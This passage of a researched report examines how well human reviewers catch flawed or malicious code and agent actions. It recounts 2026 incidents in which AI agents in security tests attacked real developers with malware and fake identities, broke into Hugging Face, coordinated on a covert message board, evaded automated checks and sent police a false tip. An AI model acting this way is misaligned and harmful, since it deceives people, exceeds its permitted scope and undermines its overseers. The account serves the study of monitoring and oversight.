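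Reviewers in the 2022 experiment who missed MD5 most often blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Someone who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe can read the line closely and find nothing wrong with it. Those who missed the logged password more often said they had overlooked it or concentrated on something else. Others supplied an innocent explanation. One reviewer thought another part of the software might replace MD5 with a different method, and another assumed somebody else would assess security separately.

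This may be why the checklists added so little. A checklist can remind a reviewer to ask whether the program protects passwords with a strong method, but the reviewer still has to know the answer. One person with a checklist judged MD5 a good choice. Others ignored the list or read it only after finishing. Reviewers with the 7-item list did catch MD5 slightly more often, 68% compared with 61%. With about 40 people in each group, that difference could reflect a small benefit, but it could easily be chance.

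Adding reviewers also helps, but it takes much more reviewer time than adding an instruction. If four reviewers worked independently without the security instruction, each with the 21% catch rate for MD5, at least one would find it 61% of the time, the same rate as one reviewer with the instruction. For the logged password, it would take about 20 reviewers without the instruction to match one with it, although this figure is very rough because it depends on a single successful reviewer. Colleagues on the same team would probably do worse, since they tend to share the same gaps in knowledge.

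People hired specifically to look for security flaws can still miss them. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, includes an experiment, first published in 2013, in which 30 paid reviewers examined a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. None found all seven. Their performance was poor overall and varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted it.

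Andreina and colleagues likewise found no link between success and experience in reviewing smart contracts. General programming skill did seem to matter in the gym tasks, but those tasks tested for functional bugs rather than security vulnerabilities. A person's habits may predict success at finding security flaws better than years of experience. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, people who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to find some of the flaws.

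An explanation from the AI may not help either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when the program runs. Adding plain-language explanations did not help overall. Perhaps a fluent explanation makes a wrong assertion more convincing as often as it helps someone see the mistake.

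### The cost in false alarms

Every participant in the two experiments by Braz and colleagues reviewed code that contained a flaw, so the experiments do not measure how often reviewers reject sound code. Some of the improvement from the security instruction may therefore have come from reviewers being more willing to report problems. That willingness is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the researchers counted a catch only when a reviewer identified the actual flaw.

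In the experiment with 30 paid reviewers, those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. Some of the reviewers who seemed better may simply have reported anything that looked doubtful, leaving someone else to work out which problems were real.

False reports were also common among the smart-contract developers. In the file with the missing approval check, 4 developers found the real flaw and 5 reported a security flaw that did not exist. In another file, 4 found at least one real flaw and 4 reported a false one. In the third file, 2 found the real flaw and nobody reported a false one. A project manager could not have assumed that most of these reports were right.

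Kaufman and Murali had programmers judge both correct and incorrect assertions. The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions, with a false alarm rate of 26% on the correct ones, which gives a *d′* of about 0.6. They could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement.

### Mistakes and deliberate flaws

The flaws in these experiments imitated honest mistakes, but for any particular flaw, the results probably also apply when an agent or a person plants it on purpose. A missing check looks the same whether someone forgot it or left it out deliberately, so a reviewer who sees only the code should be equally likely to notice it in either case.

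But deliberate flaws may differ from accidental ones. Braz and colleagues chose common, well-known flaws for their 2022 experiment and confirmed that security engineers could find them. Someone who wanted a flaw to survive review would have reason to avoid such familiar mistakes. Even among the flaws researchers chose, catch rates ranged from 3% for the logged password, when reviewers had no reminder, to 75% for the missing refunds. An average over accidental flaws could therefore greatly overstate how often reviewers would catch deliberate ones.

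In a 2023 laboratory study, 30 professional developers wrote short programs, 20 of them with AI coding assistants that the researchers had compromised to suggest insecure code. Ten of the 20 used an assistant that wrote whole passages of code, and 34 of the 40 security-relevant parts of their finished programs were insecure, compared with 16 of 38 for the ten developers who had no assistant. All ten who used that assistant, including four security specialists, kept at least one of its insecure suggestions.

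The study provides limited evidence about deliberate flaws. The suggestions contained well-known mistakes, and on one task nine of the ten developers without an assistant made such a mistake themselves. The participants were also trying to complete a program, not reviewing someone else's. The results mainly show that developers often accept insecure code from an assistant, which would be a problem even if the mistakes were accidental.

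Finding a deliberate flaw may also be less useful than finding an accidental one. Reviewers who find a missing check normally assume the author made a mistake, ask for a correction and accept the rest of the code. If the author left the check out on purpose, the reviewer has caught one harmful action but dismissed evidence that there may be others. The experiments end when a reviewer finds or fixes the flaw, so they cannot show how often this would happen.

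Participants in the experiments also knew little or nothing about who had written the code or why. Someone who receives a real malicious contribution can look at the sender's history and behaviour, and may refuse the code because of them even if nothing in it looks wrong.

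## Malicious code that an open-source maintainer refused

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Each project has one or more maintainers, often volunteers, who decide what goes into it. Outsiders usually contribute by proposing a change, called a pull request, on GitHub, a website that hosts code. The maintainer sees the lines it adds and removes, the sender's description and any comments from other users. If the maintainer merges the pull request, the change becomes part of the project, and everyone who installs the next version gets it.

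Unlike the reviewers in the experiments above, maintainers can look at who sent the code and how that person behaves. But a sender can fake much of this, as an AI agent did in July 2026 while trying to put malicious code into a real project.

### The UK incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing how well seven models could break into small simulated networks. In each run, an agent worked alone for many steps to find a protected piece of data. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. They stopped every run within about an hour. They then reviewed the records of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. The counts below come from UK AISI's *Incident Report*,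 published on 4 August, and from Anthropic's later account.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent running Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the effort began after the agent's permitted attempts had failed. The agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and it looked for a project from which that machine might download software. It chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test, sent them a pull request containing malicious code, then used fake identities to press the maintainer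 to accept it.

### What the outside user and the maintainer did

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters interview, identifies the first person known to have raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The account that had submitted the request altered the code and replied that the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. A second account, supposedly belonging to a user of the project, wrote that it had reviewed the change and found it helpful.

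Demir did not know that an AI agent was behind both accounts, and their replies made him doubt his conclusion. He confirmed it by running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and using Claude to help assess the code. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

Demir had noticed the danger but almost explained it away. Rereading the discussion probably would not have helped him, because two of the accounts in it vouched for the code. He needed evidence that did not depend on anyone's word, and he got it by watching what the program did. Few of the reviewers in the experiments above had a reason to do the same.

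The institute credits the maintainer with catching the malicious code, but it is unclear whether the maintainer would have caught it without Demir's warning. Details in the institute's later research suggest that the project was small and that its maintainer normally opened and merged changes alone, often within about a minute. A stranger's pull request would have been unusual there and would have stood out more than on a busy project that receives dozens a week, so the maintainer might have looked at it carefully even without the warning.

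After the warning, the agent kept pressing the maintainers until the run reached its limit on how much text the model could process, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news site's summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic also describes an earlier case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's pull request. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

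At least one maintainer seems to have given in. In spring 2026, an account apparently run by an AI agent sent a patch to the installer of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. The patch did not appear to fix the fault it described. Other maintainers objected to the account's patches, but the account replied with one justification after another, and a maintainer merged the change. According to the blog post *an ai agent submitted code to fedora* (2026), the patch reached a release before developers removed it, and the account's owner said that someone had stolen his login details. It remains uncertain who was running the agent and whether anyone meant harm. The case is a useful counterpart to Demir's because several people had noticed a problem with the patches, but their objections did not keep this one out.

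### Why the institute thought the margin narrow

Every serious attempt failed, but the institute wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Demir's role supports this judgement. Nobody had assigned him to review the pull request, and a project cannot count on a stranger to spend an evening testing suspicious code and then argue about it in public.

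The institute's staff had no monitoring designed to watch these evaluations as they ran, and they did not see the attack while it was happening. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. Three days later, general security monitoring raised the alarm because of the unusual traffic, not the malicious code or the fake identities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

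UK AISI also warns against reading too much into the incident, because the test conditions made such behaviour more likely. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests and actions. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, staff supplied the instructions for an easier version of the test, so the agent wrongly believed that the intended route was off limits. Anthropic thinks this made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed within the rules. But some agents went out of bounds even with the right instructions.

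Because of these conditions, 9 runs out of 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders in ordinary use. The conditions matter much less for judging the human review, because the maintainer received the same pull request whether or not the agent's instructions contained a mistake, and did not know about the test.

### The follow-ups in October

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). For that report, the researchers restarted the agent just before it submitted the malicious code. A simulator responded to the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

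On long tasks, an agent works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, each making it clearer that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the agent was on the real internet. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

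Once the summary contained about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked about the situation separately from the task, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would cause harm. A human reviewer who asks an agent whether a planned action would hurt anyone may therefore get a correct and useful answer, but that answer does not predict what the agent will do next.

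Replays in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which concentrates on the same run, suggest that it matters when the agent learns that real people are involved. As Bot Mutiny reports the figures, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the task, but in only 13% when staff first edited its earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum. If that is right, a reviewer is more likely to stop an agent by objecting to its plan than by objecting halfway through, though neither set of replays tested objections from a person.

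Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges to see whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four. Anthropic's newer models were among those with low rates, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, so they might act differently when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

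When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack in these challenges, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account. Claude Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models mostly gave the harm or the rules as their reason. A model that stops only at obstacles will presumably send more malicious pull requests as it gets better at overcoming those obstacles, and maintainers would then have to catch more of these requests.

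The October analyses explain the agent's conduct but add little about the maintainer's. They show that the attempt was not a fluke, so other maintainers may face the same decision. According to Anthropic, the institute has committed to running such evaluations without internet access until it has stronger controls.

### When nobody has to approve the code

The UK incident was one of several that AI developers disclosed that summer, including one at OpenAI a week before the institute's alarm. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, by contrast, no maintainer had to give permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in security tests from the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

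In one test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software and doesn't require a person to approve packages before they are published. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the agent used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later judged the UK incident to be about as severe, with more dishonesty but somewhat less overreach. The outcomes were very different, and one obvious reason is that the GitHub project had a maintainer who could refuse the code. The comparison is loose, though, because the two attacks also differed in their targets and methods.

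In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. In the fourth incident, the January case that Anthropic's first search had missed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems.

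After that failure, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude, which reviewed them and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. A search this large is reassuring about attacks that resemble the known ones. But it depends on an AI model recognising harm in the transcripts, and no human could check more than a tiny part of the model's work. The runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

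A model's stated reasons can mislead even reviewers who know which transcripts to read. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation after closer study, concluding that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real. It also regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed.

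Anthropic also tested whether its existing safeguards would have stopped the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the auto mode classifier from the approval experiment would have blocked two. These results support the institute's preference for technical barriers, although Anthropic tested its own products on cases it already knew about.

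Some recipients of an agent's work have no way of knowing they should be suspicious. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed in October that a Claude model, during a test, had used the Philadelphia police's ordinary tip form to send them an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

### Test patches for the Linux kernel

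In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested a similar situation on real maintainers. They sent a handful of patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to find out whether reviewers would accept changes that looked useful but introduced a fault. They used invented names and did not ask for the developers' consent.

In April 2021, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman suspected that the university had resumed sending bad patches. He asked other developers to stop accepting its contributions and began reviewing everything they had already accepted from it. That May, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, whose members are elected from the kernel community, reported that developers had caught or ignored all the invalid test patches. The board concluded that the review process had worked as intended.

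The faulty patches stayed out of Linux whether they were "caught" or "ignored", but only "caught" means that a reviewer recognised something wrong. An ignored patch may have reached someone who was busy. It still stays out of the kernel, because a patch that nobody answers does not go in. An agent that acts unless someone stops it has the opposite default, so a reviewer who ignores its action lets it through. The Board also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was assessing its own community's work.

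In a wider review, developers re-examined 435 earlier contributions from the university. Most were sound, but 39, or 9%, were incorrect and needed fixing. These were apparently honest mistakes, and all of them had passed the same review process that kept out the few deliberate faults. The 9% doesn't measure how often reviewers miss faults, because nobody counted how many faulty contributions they rejected over the same years.

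The developers who did the second review were also working from a list of contributions from a source they no longer trusted, whereas the first reviewers saw ordinary patches from a university. Similarly, some of the reviewers in the security experiments were told to look for flaws.

### What one refusal shows about the catch rate

People usually hear of an attack because somebody caught it, which makes reviewers look better than they are. The UK incident is less affected by this bias. The institute had complete records of what the agent did, and its alarm came from network traffic, so it would almost certainly have found out about the pull request even if the maintainer had merged it. The refusal is therefore close to a fair test of a reviewer, though it is a single case.

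A single catch is compatible with almost any catch rate. If maintainers caught only 5% of such pull requests, this one would still have had a 5% chance of being refused, so at the usual 5% significance level the refusal rules out only catch rates below 5%. If reviewers stop all of *n* comparable attempts, the result rules out catch rates below 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all stopped | Lowest catch rate not ruled out |
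|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

The Minnesota patches would belong near the second row only if an ignored patch counts as a catch. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally hard to spot. Most of the attempts in the UK incident came from one agent pursuing one plan, so the institute's 19 actions can't be treated as 19 independent trials.

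One refusal also doesn't show how often the maintainer raises false alarms. The maintainer in the UK case gave security as the reason for closing the request, which is better evidence of judgement than a refusal over style or lack of time. To measure that judgement, researchers would need to know how many harmless requests from unknown senders the same maintainer had refused. They can't get that number from a project with almost no outside contributors.

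The malware in the pull request was also fairly easy to recognise once someone ran it, and Demir could watch its malicious behaviour in a sandbox. Many of the flaws in the code review experiments would have passed that test, because the program works as expected until somebody supplies an unusual input. Refusing obvious malware with the help of a warning is very weak evidence of how the same maintainer would handle a missing security check. An outside reviewer's refusal also could not have prevented a case like the XZ Utils backdoor, whose author had become a maintainer.

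Even a high catch rate may protect software poorly when there are many projects to attack. One catch can stop a plan with several steps, but an attacker who tries many projects separately needs only one maintainer to miss the malicious code. If each of ten maintainers independently had a 90% chance of refusing a malicious pull request, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That chance falls if a maintainer who refuses one also reports it, because GitHub can then suspend the sender's account before the next maintainer decides. In the UK case, GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts during the tests, and the agent appealed.

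## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: warnings that staff saw weeks earlier

In July 2026, about two weeks before the UK incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the preceding weeks. The main account of what they saw and decided is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. OpenAI did not publish the staff's reasoning, so any explanation of their decisions is partly guesswork.

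### Late May: messages and internet access

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which were meant to keep them apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. The agents could install software from an internal package store. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes the next day and began to write their own. The store gradually became what OpenAI calls a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared login details for the store, so they could create the board without breaking into anything.

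By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

Both kinds of behaviour were allowed in some form. OpenAI let some training runs use the internet through a controlled service, and it trained its models to work in groups using an official messaging tool. Cheating was also a familiar problem, and agents usually cheated by looking for answers on public websites. The team could therefore have thought it was seeing a wrong setting or another attempt to cheat. OpenAI has not said what the team thought or whom it told.

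A note asking for a missing file is harmless on its own. The danger came from many agents sharing what they had learned about getting around restrictions, and the team apparently saw only one agent's part in this.

### 27 June: the decision to let the test run

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym made themselves administrators of the package store. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

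The next day, a security tool warned that something was scanning OpenAI's internal research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

These responders found the source of the activity and described it accurately, but they seem to have explained it away. A program told to practise hacking can be expected to scan a network. That explains the scanning, but not why the agents explored OpenAI's network or wrote to one another. ExploitGym gave each agent its own target to attack, the agents were supposed to work alone, and nothing in the test required them to do either.

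The responders may not have known that. Security staff can know that a test involves hacking without knowing which machines the agents are allowed to attack. OpenAI's account also gives no sign that they had heard about the sighting in May, from which they could have learned that the message board was not unique to this test. They also seem to have missed the administrator accounts that the agents had created the evening before. This alert came on a Saturday and the next two on Sundays, so the responders may have had fewer colleagues to ask.

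### Why an attack looks normal in a test of attack skills

Security staff usually recognise intruders by behaviour that is rare in ordinary work, but agents in a hacking test behave that way all the time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs go out of bounds and an alarm catches 90 of them. Suppose also that the alarm goes off in 0.1% of harmless runs when the agents are doing office work, but in half of harmless runs when they are practising hacking.

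| Agents' task | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| Hacking test | 90 | 4,950 | 1.8% |

The catch rate is 90% in both cases, but during the hacking test only one alarm in 56 is real, so staff who conclude that each alarm is "only the test" will nearly always be right.

A more useful warning sign is behavior that is rare in harmless hacking runs, such as contacting a machine outside the test or exchanging messages with agents on other tasks. The responders had found both on 27 June, so they had better evidence of a problem than the scan alone.

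The staff also had less help than usual. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most its models could do. It already had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on these tests. The responders had to rely on general security tools, which can detect unusual traffic but not what an agent is trying to achieve.

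### 5 July: repairing the flaw

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package store so heavily that it stopped working. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised additions to the software and changed settings, and recognised that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its data, cancelled the agents' login details and blocked the weakness. OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker on 6 July, and testing resumed on 7 July.

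This compromise was obviously serious, and the responders treated it that way. But they could still reassure themselves that it was a software flaw, because agents whose job was to find weaknesses had found one and staff had repaired it.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. The May team had seen an agent use the board and the June responders had identified it, but by 5 July the people handling a much more serious incident still lacked this information. Rebuilding the store incidentally cleared the board from the live system, although the old messages presumably survived in the data that responders had kept.

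Knowing about the board could have changed how the leaders saw the problem. Some of the agents that OpenAI launched in July had been trained while the board existed, and repairing the software would not remove any habits they had learned. Soon after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route, and by that evening they had a new message board.

This makes it doubtful that stopping the test on 27 June would have been enough. OpenAI paused some tests on 5 July, and the behaviour returned within about a day of the restart. An earlier pause would probably have helped only if someone had used it to find out why separate agents were working together.

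### 11 to 20 July: the breach

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet. The breach began the next day. By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code. They took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised server process to administrator-level control in several parts of the network.

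OpenAI's timeline records no internal alert between 5 and 19 July, so nobody there seems to have had to decide what to do about the agents during the breach. Hugging Face detected the breach when an AI-assisted system connected several warning signs, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It correctly concluded that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but did not know whose system it was.

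Hugging Face was not running a hacking test, so its staff could not find an innocent explanation for the same kind of behaviour as readily. They still did not stop the attack before it spread over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The staff who made the inquiry apparently did not suspect their own agents. Two days later, just after noon UTC, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around the package store, where the agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including login details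 for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Neither company's records showed the whole incident. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July.

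### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. That week, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

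About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards off.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents found a way to get the correct answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to evade this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

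The investigators found little evidence that agents tried to hide from human reviewers, as opposed to automatic checks. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, but none in which it tried to.

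METR also read a transcript from 26 June, the day before the on-call decision, in which an agent observed that agents with different tasks had made a bulletin board and were trying to help each other. Anyone who read that passage at the time could have seen the danger in plain words, and would have had the information that OpenAI's leaders lacked on 5 July.

### Finding the right transcript

The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. If the average transcript had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. Reading the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files would take that person about nine working weeks at 20 seconds each. Many of these messages are in an abbreviated style that even the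 investigators found hard to follow.

OpenAI had also picked out most of these transcripts by searching for the message board's location, which staff could do only because they already knew about the board. Someone checking the agents in early July without this knowledge would have had to choose among tens of thousands of runs.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of their reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

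AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code. One AI reader's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious, and a second AI reader partly excused it because other agents on the message board had approved. The human investigators corrected this account, but they expect other errors remain. They also could not rule out that the AI readers had deliberately misled them, although they saw no specific sign of this.

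The records were not fully reliable because parts were missing and agents had tampered with some entries. METR's totals are probably sound as rough figures, but its findings about what the agents intended are less certain because they depend on AI summaries that people could only partly check.

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated and agreed the questions in advance. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the warnings, and the investigators did not see the company's technical report before publication. They took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR says it removed nothing important beyond what the investigators point out. The investigation therefore provides independent evidence about the agents but almost none about the staff, so the account of what people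 at OpenAI knew in May, June and early July comes mainly from the company.

### Could staff have known?

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI admitted a mistake only in the second wording. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident that week, so the company had reason to choose its words carefully.

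Outside commentators were harsher. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a firm that advises security teams, focuses on the response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. More precisely, one team knew, and the leaders handling the July incident apparently did not have all the information. The headline also goes further than OpenAI did, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

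Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in experiments published in 1975. Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it.

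When the alert came on 27 June, the on-call staff did not know, as readers now do, what would happen two weeks later. They may have traced many similar alerts to harmless hacking tests. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts there were, so readers can't tell whether this one stood out at the time.

Some of the criticism survives this objection. Forbidden internet access broke a rule when it happened, and staff could recognise that without foreseeing a breach. There were also warnings before anyone knew the outcome. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives to say that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Hindsight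 can't have shaped those emails, but it may have affected which emails became news, because journalists seldom report warnings about disasters that never happen.

Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks OpenAI should replace its management. A less sweeping criticism is about how much risk justified a pause. If a pause does harm *C*, a breach does harm *H* and the pause would prevent the breach, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose a pause loses one day of work and a breach loses 100. Staff should then stop the test at any risk above 1%. In the invented hacking test above, 1.8% of alarms were real, so stopping would be right even though 55 of every 56 alarms were false. If alarms are frequent, this policy might make testing almost impossible. Asking the people who run the test whether agents should be exchanging messages would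 be a much less disruptive first step.

By this reasoning, the decision of 27 June could have been a mistake even if a breach was very unlikely. Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how likely the breach was, but the argument still applies if the chance was small.

### What newer monitoring would have caught

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. This is plausible, since the agents often stated their intentions openly. But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI was partly testing it on the same incident it had used to improve it. A fairer test would use incidents that didn't inform the improvements. OpenAI also did not publish how often the system raises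 false alarms during harmless hacking tests.

The same questions apply to auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI ran it on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI calls this result preliminary and does not say how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged.

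Even a perfect monitor would only have produced another alert for a person to judge. The late-May sighting came more than six weeks before the breach, and the on-call staff traced the agents' activity two weeks before the breach. A warning one day ahead would have come after both, although it might have given a much clearer picture of what the agents were doing.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, responders would have paused the test about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

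The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because responders who believed the scan was a normal part of a hacking test could have declared the alert false well within half an hour. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must report to more senior people, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The list would address the June mistake more directly, because staff would have to report a message board even if they thought they knew why it was there.

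## Trusted people who did harm: the XZ Utils backdoor and insider cases

OpenAI's staff had warnings for more than six weeks before the breach. Some organisations have failed for years to notice harm by a trusted person. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or the maintainer of a software project, who misuses it. For the purposes of review, insiders resemble AI agents because their harmful actions are mixed in with a lot of useful work and often use the same permissions as that work.

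### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free data compression programs that many versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it for years when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch in October 2021. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Collin had accepted four of Tan's patches by late April 2022.

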